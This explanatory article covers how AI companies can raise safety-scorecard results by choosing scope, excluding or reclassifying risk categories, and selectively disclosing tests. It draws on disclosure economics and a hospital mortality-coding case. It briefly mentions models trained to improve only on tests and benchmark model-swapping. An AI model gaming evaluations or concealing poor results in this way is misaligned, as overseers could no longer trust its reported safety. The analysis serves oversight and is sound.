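# Gaming of AI safety scorecards through self-declared scope and category choices

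## What are AI safety scorecards, and who decides what they cover?

AI safety scorecards are published ratings that combine several indicators into a grade or score for each AI company. Research groups and advocacy organisations compile them, largely from documents the companies publish, so that regulators, investors and the public can compare firms whose internal practices they cannot see. A company's score can depend on what the rater leaves out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, attributed the difference to their decision to score only each company's formal safety policy and exclude its research papers and model cards, the reports a company publishes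 about a new model. Meta had promised more in its policy, particularly about working out how a model could cause a catastrophe and about monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's policy relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

In that case the rater chose what to leave out and gave its reasons, but a rated company can also affect the comparison. In the evidence that reviewers read for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is listed under cybersecurity as "High" but below "Critical". The matching entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 begins "RSP Decisions not applicable", referring to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had tested the model's hacking skills with 35 capture-the-flag exercises and 1,507 tasks in reproducing software flaws, and the UK's AI Security Institute had run a simulated attack on a corporate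 network. But Anthropic did not assign the model a level of cyber risk under its own policy, so a reader can't compare the two firms by level even though both did the testing. Nothing in the entry suggests that Anthropic arranged this to look better.

The *scope* of a rating or rule is the set of risks, models, uses, people or activities it applies to. Scope is *self-declared* when the rated organisation sets it or strongly influences it. A *risk category* is a type of harm that companies and raters assess separately, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. An *exclusion* leaves a case, model, use or risk category out of the count. *Reclassification* keeps the case on record but moves it to a category that is scored more leniently or not at all. *Coverage* is the share of what a company should assess that it actually assesses. A company that tests for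 four of eight serious risks has a coverage of one half, however well it does on those four. The *denominator* is the set of cases over which the rater calculates a rate or average, so if the rater averages over the four tested risks, those four are the denominator.

A rater also needs a rule for filling in missing values, which statisticians call *imputation*. Stelling and colleagues give 0% to any criterion that a policy does not mention, so an omission lowers the score. The Index has no fixed rule. Where companies had disclosed little about whistleblowing, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation either. Missing information can therefore count against a company or slightly in its favour, depending on the reviewer.

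### The main scorecards

The AI Safety Index is the broadest of the scorecards still in use. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes it about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, came out in July and used evidence up to 3 June. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). "Existential safety" means a company's preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The indicators include scores on public benchmarks, whether a company rewards people who find safety flaws, and the quality of its whistleblowing policy.

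The institute's staff gather the evidence into sheets. Seven outside reviewers, some machine-learning professors and others governance specialists, then give each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every reviewer grades every domain. The institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, so each reviewer decides how much a missing test, for example, should count against a good benchmark result. The institute averages the reviewers' grades into a domain score and the domain scores into an overall grade, using the American scale on which an A is worth 4.0. Individual reviewers' grades stay confidential.

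This design makes it hard for outsiders to work out how much an exclusion affects the overall score. If reviewers weighed all indicators in a domain equally, one indicator in a domain of four would account for about 4% of the overall score, and one of the ten under information sharing for less than 2%. In practice, a reviewer may ignore a gap or give the whole domain a low grade because of it.

| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Score, December 2025 |
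|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not included |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C on a drop of 0.03 points. Larger changes also need careful interpretation, because the Future of Life Institute changed the index's scope between editions. The previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), had seven indicators under current harms. The Summer 2026 edition has nine, with new indicators for major safety incidents and military use. xAI lost half a point in that edition, the first for which it did not return the institute's survey. It is unclear from the published averages how much of the drop came from xAI's conduct, the new indicators or the missing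 answers.

The choice of reviewers matters too. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This may partly explain why the grades are severe, but it explains less about the ranking, since the same people judged all nine companies.

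SaferAI's ratings are narrower and more detailed. They cover only *frontier safety frameworks*, which are companies' published policies on how they identify, test for and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of these against 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so the low scores partly reflect how young the field is. They also warn that a company with sound practices but thin documentation can score below one with weaker practices and better documentation. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati firm that came third.

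One small part of SaferAI's method directly addresses scope. In the scoring sheet reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), half of the sub-score for known risks depends on how many of those risks a company covers, and half on whether it justifies the ones it leaves out. The Index uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety-frameworks domain, though its own reviewers do the scoring. Because the two share indicators, their agreement on that domain is weaker evidence than agreement between scorecards with independently chosen indicators.

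AI Lab Watch was the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. The July 2025 version (Stein-Perlman, 2025) rated seven companies in seven weighted categories, including planning for dangerous capabilities and sharing information about risks. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores are now well out of date. The scores also relied heavily on judgement. One reader, commenting on Stein-Perlman's announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean.

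The Future of Life Institute had published no later edition of the Index by early December 2026, and its home page still listed the Summer 2026 one. Newer scorecards assess models more than policies. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to get each one to help reliably with a chemical, biological or cyber attack (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2 December 2026) describes a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents, in which models with freely downloadable weights did worst. When a rater runs its own tests, as FAR.AI did, a company has little say over which tests count, but it still decides which of its models outsiders can access.

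### Where a rated company shapes the scope

The Index and SaferAI's ratings depend far more on what companies write. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges in its list of limitations that "companies control what they disclose", and that this makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor safety practice. It also has to assume that official reports are true, because it cannot check them.

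Much of a scorecard's scope comes from the companies' own safety frameworks. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* that a company uses its framework to set out the threats that concern it most, the test results that would signal danger, and the safeguards that would then apply. No universal standard exists for an acceptable level of risk, so each developer sets its own threshold. The evaluation organisation METR compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks specific to a field of use, while other companies concentrate on catastrophes. A reviewer for the Index complained that Meta's framework "narrows what counts as in-scope risk". A rater who asks whether a company has thresholds and safeguards for the risks it tracks is therefore using a scope that the company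 partly chose.

Companies also choose which tests they report. The institute's indicator on dangerous capabilities draws on model cards and mainly covers publicly released models, because companies say too little about the ones they use in-house. The institute also does not grade what companies spend on protecting their model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, because they rarely publish that information. The effect of withholding information differs from that under SaferAI's zero rule. A company's grade may suffer if it alone leaves something out, but if nearly all companies do, the institute omits the indicator and no company's grade suffers.

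The institute tries to fill such gaps with a 35-question survey on topics such as whistleblowing rules and the independence of outside testers. Five of the nine companies answered it in 2026. Taking part is one of the 37 indicators, so a company loses credit by refusing, but one with embarrassing answers may well lose more by giving them.

Terms of use affect scope by naming the sectors and purposes for which customers may use a model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Military use under a ban is a customer's violation, but once the company permits it, it becomes part of the company's business, and a rater can ask what safeguards apply. The new indicator on military use covers these safeguards, although reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic.

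A company that permits a use of its model can still limit that use, and the limits determine what counts as a breach. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Interviewers later pressed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the model's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. On that reading, even deaths on this scale would not count as a failure under the policy.

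Mistral disputes the scope of the Index for a different reason. It publishes its model weights, so customers can alter its models and run them on their own machines. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises this approach, since the customers decide which safety controls to build in. Mistral has a point about controls that only the operator of a system can apply, but it has not published a safety framework, which it could do whatever its customers decide.

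### Risk tiers

A *risk tier* is a level of risk, defined by law or by the company, that determines which duties apply. Meta, for example, rated its model Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological threats before safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them, which met Meta's own condition for release. xAI assigned no tier in its report on Grok 4.1. Laws sort companies and systems similarly. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework. As Stelling and colleagues point out, SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, so the company influences what could count as a violation when it writes the framework. If a provider can judge for itself whether a rule covers its system, the result may be *null compliance*,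 where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report means a breach or a system outside the rule's scope.

### Scope gaming and its neighbours

*Scope gaming* means changing the declared scope to improve a rating or avoid a duty, without a matching improvement in what the rating is supposed to measure. It differs from false reporting, such as claiming to have run a test that was never run, which an auditor could catch by comparing the report with the records. A company that drops an awkward risk category can publish a report in which every sentence is true, so an auditor would need to know what should have been included. Scope gaming also differs from breaking a promise. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results. That failure neither misstated a result nor changed the declared scope.

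Training a model to pass a test changes the model but keeps the test's scope the same. This is a problem when the model improves only on the test, which can look like real progress to someone who sees only the score. During training, Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7. This is a sensible safety measure if the reduction holds up against a determined attacker, but nearly useless if it appears only in the evaluations.

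An honest focus on the worst risks is the hardest of these to distinguish from gaming, because the published document may look identical. Companies have limited staff and testing time, and there are good reasons to spend them on irreversible harms. Alaga and colleagues define a catastrophe as 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, and concede that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Any such threshold excludes some serious harms. One of the Index's reviewers found the companies' definition of dangerous capabilities "overly narrow" and objected that they did not discuss how they had chosen the risks. The second objection is probably more useful for distinguishing honest focus from gaming. Cohere, for instance, leaves out the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, and says this is because research on it is still immature. Readers may think that a poor reason,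 but they can dispute it because Cohere has published it.

Companies rarely disclose their motives, so outsiders have to infer them from evidence such as timing. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds on cyber evaluations, and the final framework, published that August, no longer included them. This sequence raises suspicion, but it would look the same if xAI had removed the thresholds because it had come to think they were badly designed.

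## How can a choice of scope raise a score when nothing else changes?

A rater scores a hypothetical AI company from 0 to 100 in five risk categories. The company gets 80 for cyberattacks, 70 for biological weapons, 60 for chemical weapons, 30 for theft of its model weights and 20 for loss of control. The categories carry equal weight, so the overall score is their mean, 52. The company then publishes a new safety framework that leaves out weight theft and loss of control. Its models, staff and safeguards do not change. The overall score rises to 70 if the rater averages the three remaining categories, but falls to 42 if the rater counts the missing ones as zero.

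### The general rule

Call the overall score S, and suppose the company drops a category with weight w and score s, where all the weights add up to 1. The dropped category contributed ws points. The others contributed S − ws, and they now share a total weight of 1 − w, so the new score is (S − ws)/(1 − w). Subtracting the old score gives:

change in score = w(S − s)/(1 − w)

The change is positive whenever s is below S, so a company gains by dropping any category in which it scores below its own average, however high or low that average is. Dropping loss of control adds 0.2 × (52 − 20)/0.8, or 8 points, and brings the score to 60. Weight theft then makes up a quarter of the total, and dropping it adds another 10 points. For a given gap between S and s, the gain rises faster than the category's weight. Dropping a category with half the total weight adds the whole gap.

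The company can still gain by dropping categories after its score reaches 70. Chemical weapons, at 60, was above the company's average at the start but is now below it, so dropping it raises the score to 75. Dropping biological weapons as well raises it to 80, the score of the company's best category. Each removal raises the score, but no real company would go that far, because a framework that covered only cyberattacks would look ridiculous.

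A company that drops loss of control gains the same 8 points whether it thinks the tests are too immature or wants to hide a bad result. But a company that dropped cyberattacks would lose 7 points, so gaming would be a poor explanation for that choice. Outsiders can seldom use the direction of the change to check for gaming, because they rarely know what the missing category would have scored.

### Five ways to change the scope

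Dropping a category is the crudest method. The hypothetical company deleted two headings from its framework, and anyone who compares the old and new versions can see the change.

Reclassifying a case is harder to spot, because every category stays on the scorecard. Suppose the hypothetical company's 20 for loss of control means that its model behaved safely in 20 of 100 test runs. The company then reclassifies 50 of the 80 failures as software faults, which the rater does not score. That leaves 20 safe runs out of 50, which raises the category score to 40 and the overall score to 56. Some of those failures may really have been software faults, but a reader would need the records of the individual runs to judge.

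A company can also change the unit that the rater assesses. Suppose the hypothetical company has a second version of its model that scores 40 in each of the first three categories, 60 for weight theft and 70 for loss of control, a mean of 50. If the company submits whichever version scores higher in each category, its score is 68, although no customer can use a model that safe. Something similar reportedly happened with capability tests. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that the Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks" to get better results. This is one former insider's account and isn't about safety tests, but the same method would work on a safety scorecard.

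The unit being rated can be too small even when nobody intends to mislead. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction errors" for wrong conclusions that people draw when they treat part of a system as the whole. Their main example is testing a model in isolation, since risk also depends on the hardware, the surrounding software and how the company is run. A company that submits only its public chatbot for rating leaves out whatever its staff do with unreleased models.

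A company can raise its score by choosing among optional measures when a rater accepts several kinds of evidence. The hypothetical company has run six loss-of-control tests, with scores of 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40, and the rater asks for any two. The company submits the 30 and the 40, so its category score becomes 35 instead of 20, and its overall score becomes 55. In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1981) modelled a similar situation with a salesman and a buyer. He showed that if the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data, the salesman reports the most favourable items. The buyer in the model assumes that everything withheld is no better than the worst item reported. A rater who reasoned this way would assume that the other four tests scored 30 or below, but would first have to know that the company had run six.

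*GardenBench* (2026) describes the same practice in capability testing, where developers can publish the benchmarks on which a model does well and leave out the rest. It adds that outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than the developers reported. Top scores can matter a great deal to companies, which reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get one on the reasoning test ARC-AGI, according to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025). However, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found no statistically significant evidence of strategic reporting or of training towards publicised tests when it compared estimates of model ability from nine benchmarks that leading developers had publicised with estimates from ten that they had not. With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily miss a modest effect, but it is evidence against the idea that selective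 reporting badly distorts the overall picture of what models can do.

A company can also game scope without any averaging, by staying just under a threshold. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the main disclosure rules in the EU and California apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ computing operations respectively. Suppose the hypothetical company faces a limit of 10²⁶, stops training at 9.9 × 10²⁵, and gets the remaining improvement from a technique that the official count omits. The model is as capable and as dangerous as one above the threshold, but fewer duties apply to it. If the company had settled for a weaker model instead, the threshold might have reduced the risk, and this would not be scope gaming.

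### What the rater does with a gap

Every rule that raters use for missing data in effect replaces a category's true score, s, with another value, m. If the category has weight w, the company's overall score changes by w(m − s), so leaving the category out raises the score whenever m is greater than s. Ignoring the gap is the same as filling it with the company's average in its remaining categories, so a company gains by dropping its weak categories. The table shows the effect of four rules on the company that dropped weight theft and loss of control, assuming that the other companies average 40 in each of those categories and that the lowest published score is 10.

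| Rater's rule | Value given to each missing category | Overall score (52 before) | Dropping a category pays if its true score is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 70 | 70 | below the company's overall score |
| Use the average of the companies that report | 40 | 58 | below that average |
| Use the lowest published score | 10 | 46 | below that lowest score |
| Count it as zero | 0 | 42 | never |

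If a rater fills gaps with the average of the companies that report, a company that would score below that average can raise its score by not reporting. Its withdrawal also raises the average, which gives other companies a reason to stop reporting. Suppose five companies would score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on loss of control. The company on 20 stops reporting, and the rater credits it with 45, the average of the other four. The company on 30 can now get 50 by doing the same. If the companies on 40 and 50 follow in turn, only the company on 60 still reports, and the rater credits all five with 60.

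Scoring an omitted risk as zero removes the direct gain from leaving it out, but the penalty is smallest where safety is worst. The hypothetical company would lose 4 points by dropping loss of control and 16 by dropping cyberattacks. It may accept losing 4 points to keep its score of 20 on loss of control out of the newspapers. The zero also penalizes honest exclusions, such as a risk that a company's product can't pose. If a rater scores written policies, as SaferAI does, the rule may lead companies to write more without improving safety, because a few sentences on the missing subject are enough to avoid the zero.

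The Future of Life Institute dropped an indicator on spending for weight protection because hardly any company reported on it. Dropping an indicator for this reason ignores the missing information for every company, and the companies with the most to hide gain most. A rater can also publish the full range of possible scores, here 42 to 82, instead of choosing a value.

### Why silence should count against a company

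Readers of a safety report also have to decide what a gap means, usually without a rule for doing so. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) offers one, using the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may not lie, but may stay silent or say something vague, such as "at least six". Buyers reason that a seller with seven apples would have said "at least seven", so "at least six" must mean six. By the same reasoning, they take silence to mean that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what they hear, the seller does best by giving the exact number.

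Grossman deliberately chose a seller with no competitors and no repeat customers, who has the strongest reason to mislead. Full disclosure won even there.

Economists call this process unravelling. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will expect about 2.9 from the others. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing their grades too, which lowers the employer's estimate of the rest to 2.45, and so on down to the bottom of the range.

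If this worked for AI companies, the choice of scope would hardly matter. Readers would take a missing loss-of-control result as the worst possible one, so the hypothetical company would publish its score of 20 rather than have them assume zero. No regulator would need to require companies to disclose their results, though someone would still have to punish false statements.

The result depends on strict assumptions that publishing costs nothing, that readers can verify what a company publishes, and that they know the company has the information. Milgrom, who reached the same conclusion as Grossman, pointed out that the last condition requires a buyer to be able to check even a salesman's claim that "I have reported everything I know". He suggested studying a buyer who cannot check how much data the salesman holds, but left that case open.

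### When outsiders cannot tell whether a test exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when disclosing it would reveal no business secret. His best-known answer is that investors can't be sure the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) lists several later models in which unravelling also fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and nobody can prove that they have none.

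An AI company that may or may not have tested for loss of control is in this position. Let p be the chance, in the eyes of outsiders, that it ran no test, and assume that results are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A silent company may have no result, in which case outsiders expect 50. Or it may have a result below some cut-off T, which would be T/2 on average. A company whose result is exactly T gains nothing by either speaking or keeping quiet, so T must equal the score that outsiders expect from a silent company. Using the formula in Smith's lecture, the cut-off solves:

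p(T − 50) + (1 − p)T²/200 = 0

If outsiders think the company is equally likely to have run the test or not, the cut-off is about 41. Companies publish results above the cut-off and withhold those below it. Readers assign a 41 to every company that publishes no result, and about three in ten of these companies are withholding one. The hypothetical company would withhold both its 20 and its 30, and readers who filled the two gaps with 41 would give it about 58 overall instead of 52.

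The cut-off falls as outsiders become more certain that a test took place. If there is a 10% chance that the company ran no test, the cut-off is 24. At 1% it is 9, and at 0% it is 0, which is Grossman's result. The model is simplified, and real safety results won't be spread evenly, but it explains why a rater gains so much from learning that a test exists, even before seeing the result.

Outsiders often lack that knowledge about AI companies. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings, and that developers have substantial influence over the scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. Stelling and colleagues rated twelve companies and gave each of them 0% for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Readers therefore can't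 treat the absence of a critical report as good news, although a missing promise doesn't show that anyone suppressed a report.

The problem is probably worse for models with downloadable weights. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded such models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. But the safety section often gave only a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing any test or observed failure, so a reader could not tell whether the developer had tested the model. Download counts were also almost unrelated to how much information a card contained about governance. Unravelling requires an audience that penalises developers for not disclosing information, and these users apparently don't. However, the researchers measured documentation by counting keywords, which is a crude measure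 of its quality.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an arrangement in which outside evaluators would announce that they had reviewed a named developer, with the purpose and dates, but would not publish their findings. Readers would know that the review took place but, the paper notes, would learn nothing about what the evaluators found. In Grossman's terms, they could still infer something from the developer's silence if the developer was free to publish the findings and chose not to. They could infer nothing from it if the contract forbade publication whatever the outcome.

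Publishing can also harm a company, which gives it a more respectable reason to keep quiet. If the harm is as bad as losing 10 points, the cut-off in the version of the model from Smith's lecture is 20, even when everyone knows that the company ran the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) found large differences between developers in how they report chemical and biological tests, and suggests that some may leave out examples for fear of revealing dangerous information. The fear is reasonable, but the most hazardous details will tend to come from the models that did worst, so a company with a good reason to withhold them may look just like one that is hiding a failure.

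In the models so far, the test already exists, but a company also decides whether to run one. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) summarises work by DeMarzo and colleagues in which the informed party first picks a test, then either discloses the outcome or pretends that the test was inconclusive. An AI company that expects a bad result may prefer not to test, since then there is no record for an employee to leak. Secrecy doesn't always reduce testing, though. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a result by Henry in which researchers sometimes do more work when nobody can observe it, to offset the suspicion that they publish only their successes.

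Companies also disclose more bad news than these theories predict. Smith cites a study of earnings forecasts which found that models of voluntary disclosure could not explain how often managers announced bad results. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out later. Both motives could apply to AI companies, so they would probably hide less than the 41 in the example implies.

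### When the choice of scope changes the work

The company in the worked example changed only its declared scope, but its safety work would probably change over time too, because progress in the categories it dropped no longer raises its score. Under the original scope, a 10-point improvement in any category added 2 points to the overall score. After the exclusion, the same improvement adds 3.3 points in cyberattacks and nothing in loss of control. Suppose the company moves staff from loss of control to cyberattacks, and its cyberattacks score rises from 80 to 85 while its loss of control score falls from 20 to 5. The published score rises from 70 to 71.7, while the mean of all five categories drops from 52 to 50.

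Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, provide the standard theory of this effect. In their model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, so paying for the measured tasks draws attention away from the unmeasured ones. Their leading example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics feared would crowd out curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for attention, and sometimes a fixed wage is best. Attaching money or legal privileges to a high score on a scorecard is therefore riskier when important categories lie outside the scorecard's scope.

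The effect depends on how easily attention moves between tasks. A network security specialist can't readily take over research on loss of control, and attention will shift less in a company that gives the two jobs to separate teams with separate budgets. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend assigning easily measured and poorly measured tasks to different people. *Interaction between Information Acquisition, Operating Activities, and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) extends their reasoning to managers who can choose whether to publish a measure. These managers still put too many resources into the tasks that most affect the measure, and this influences whether they disclose it.

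Goodhart's law, a better-known principle, covers some of the same ground. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control (quoted in Central Banking's *Lifetime Achievement: Charles Goodhart*). People usually cite the law when somebody games a target, but the original case was partly about scope. According to *Goodhart's Law or Duck Shoving* (2025), a blog post that draws on the economists Chrystal and Mizen, banks responded to controls by creating financial instruments that the official measure of money did not count, so the measure stayed accurate for what it covered but covered less of what mattered.

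Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Campbell's examples included police forces that improved their figures by excluding complaints from their records and reclassifying crimes as less serious. He acknowledged that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. The law does not predict how large the distortion will be or which indicators will suffer most, so it is better grounds for suspecting that a particular company has gamed its score than for concluding that it has.

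### Reviewers without fixed weights

All these calculations assume that the rater uses a formula. When reviewers set their own weights, as they do within each domain of the AI Safety Index, a company can't calculate that dropping loss of control from its scope would raise its score by 8 points.

The company can still make a reasonable guess about whether leaving out categories will raise its score. Suppose seven reviewers assess the hypothetical company after it drops its two weakest categories. Those who ignore the gap give it 70, and those who score the missing categories as zero give it 42. If three reviewers ignore the gap, the average is 54, still above the original 52. If only two do, the average falls to 50. The exclusion can therefore raise the score even when most reviewers penalize it, as long as they do no more than give zeros for the missing categories. If one of the seven reviewers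 in the first case instead suspected concealment and gave an overall mark of 20, the average would fall below 52.

Discretion also lets a reviewer accept a good reason for an exclusion, which an automatic score of zero doesn't allow. But the reviewer has to notice the exclusion first, and it is much easier to notice that a heading has disappeared from a framework than that a company has reclassified some failed test runs or reported only two of six tests.

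## What happened when hospitals could influence which patients and measures counted?

Hospitals write the records from which raters judge them. Staff note why each patient came in, how ill the patient was and how the stay ended, and a statistical model turns these notes into a rating. The best-known rating of this kind is the hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR), which dates from Britain in the mid-1990s. CIHI's *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (2022), a methods guide from the Canadian Institute for Health Information, defines it as:

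ratio = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × 100

A hospital with a ratio of 100 has had as many deaths as the model predicted, and one above 100 has had more. CIHI counts only the 74 diagnosis groups that account for about 80% of deaths in hospital. For each patient in these groups, the model uses details such as age, sex, length of stay and other illnesses to estimate the chance of dying. The hospital's expected deaths are the sum of these chances, so ten patients who each have a 20% chance together add two expected deaths.

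This method works poorly for palliative patients, many of whom come to hospital to die in comfort. A hospital that cared for many of them would seem dangerous if the rater counted their deaths like any others. Raters therefore have a good reason to handle these patients separately, but they rely on the hospital to identify them.

### How a palliative label changes the ratio

Canada excludes palliative patients from both the observed and the expected deaths. Outside Quebec, which has its own coding rules, CIHI treats patients as palliative when the hospital records palliative care as the main reason for the stay. England keeps palliative patients in the count but raises their expected risk of death. According to *Palliative Care in the HSMR Discussion* (2022), a set of slides from Telstra, the firm that maintained the English ratio, a palliative code anywhere in the record of a stay was enough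 to raise the patient's expected risk.

Suppose a hospital has had 110 deaths against 100 expected, and its staff later review the records and label 20 of the dead patients as palliative. The model had given each of them a 20% chance of dying. In England the label raises this to 80%, in line with Telstra's finding that patients with blood poisoning were four times as likely to die if they had the label.

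| | Observed deaths | Expected deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before relabelling | 110 | 100 | 110 |
| Canadian rule: remove the 20 patients | 90 | 96 | 94 |
| English rule: raise their expected risk | 110 | 112 | 98 |

Under either rule the hospital moves from worse than expected to better than expected, although the same people have died. In England the label helps the hospital whether or not the patient survives, but in Canada it helps only if the patient dies. Removing a death there almost always lowers the ratio, because each death counts as a whole observed death but only a fraction of an expected one. Removing a survivor raises the ratio slightly.

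An auditor would struggle to call many of these labels false. For example, a patient with advanced cancer who comes in with pneumonia and dies two weeks later could reasonably go under either heading.

### Canada before and after publication

CIHI first released the ratios of large hospitals in November 2007. Hospitals with high ratios received harsh publicity, and some blamed misunderstandings about palliative coding. The national ratio then fell, which supporters of publication took as a sign that publishing the ratios was working.

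Chong, Nguyen and Wilcox, in *Trends in Canadian hospital standardised mortality ratios and palliative care coding 2004–2010*, checked how much of the fall in mortality ratios could have come from labelling patients as palliative. They used records of 12.6 million discharges from 606 hospitals, covering all of Canada except Quebec, and compared the two years from April 2004 with the two years from April 2008. The mortality ratio was 8.55 points lower in the later period. They measured palliative coding with a second ratio, which divided the number of patients coded as palliative by the number expected from patients' ages, cancers, treatments and lengths of stay. This ratio started at 100 and rose by almost 49 points, although the abstract measures the rise from 2004–2006 and the results section from 2006–2008. The mortality ratio tended to fall as the coding ratio rose, with a correlation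 of −0.86.

Chong and colleagues then put the palliative patients back into the mortality ratio. This required some guesswork, because CIHI's model doesn't estimate the risk of death for patients whose main diagnosis is palliative care. Their three approaches gave results ranging from a fall of 6.35 points to a rise of 2.30. From the 6.35-point fall, they estimated that palliative coding accounted for at least a quarter of the published improvement. If the ratio actually rose by 2.30 points, coding would account for all of it. They thought mortality had probably still declined, but more slowly than the published ratio indicated, and they warned that the recalculated ratios were not strictly comparable with the official one.

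If hospitals were relabelling patients as palliative to protect their reputations, those with published ratios should have done it more. CIHI publishes ratios only for hospitals with at least 2,500 relevant cases a year, so Chong and colleagues could compare these with smaller hospitals. The share of patients with any palliative diagnosis rose from 1.67% to 3.40% in the 84 larger hospitals and from 1.78% to 3.18% in the smaller ones. The smaller hospitals had no published ratio to protect, but their increase was about four-fifths as large, so most of the increase probably had a cause that affected both groups.

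The most obvious explanation for the rise in palliative coding is the national coding guidelines that CIHI issued in 2006, shortly before it announced that it would publish the ratios. Chong and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the guidelines from that of the announcement. Hospitals may also have been giving more palliative care, as hospitals elsewhere were, but the researchers doubt that this could explain so large a rise.

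The increase varied widely among hospitals. In the last year of the data, six of the 84 large hospitals had ratios at least 10 points worse once palliative patients were added back to the count. These six used the palliative label at about three and a half times the expected rate, compared with 1.4 times for the others. A regulator looking for gaming would sensibly start with these six, but the expected rate is not adjusted for whether a hospital has a palliative ward, and the hospitals were anonymous in the data. The pattern fits gaming, but the study did not test intent.

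Honest corrections can also make a hospital's labels more flattering. CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal, reported that two health authorities, Cape Breton and Fraser, responded to their ratios by reviewing the charts of patients who had recently died, and that both found coding problems. Correcting such errors is good practice, but a hospital with a bad ratio has much more reason to look for them than one with a good ratio, and it will look hardest at the records of patients who died. If every hospital corrects only the mistakes that hurt it, the national ratio falls even though every correction is accurate.

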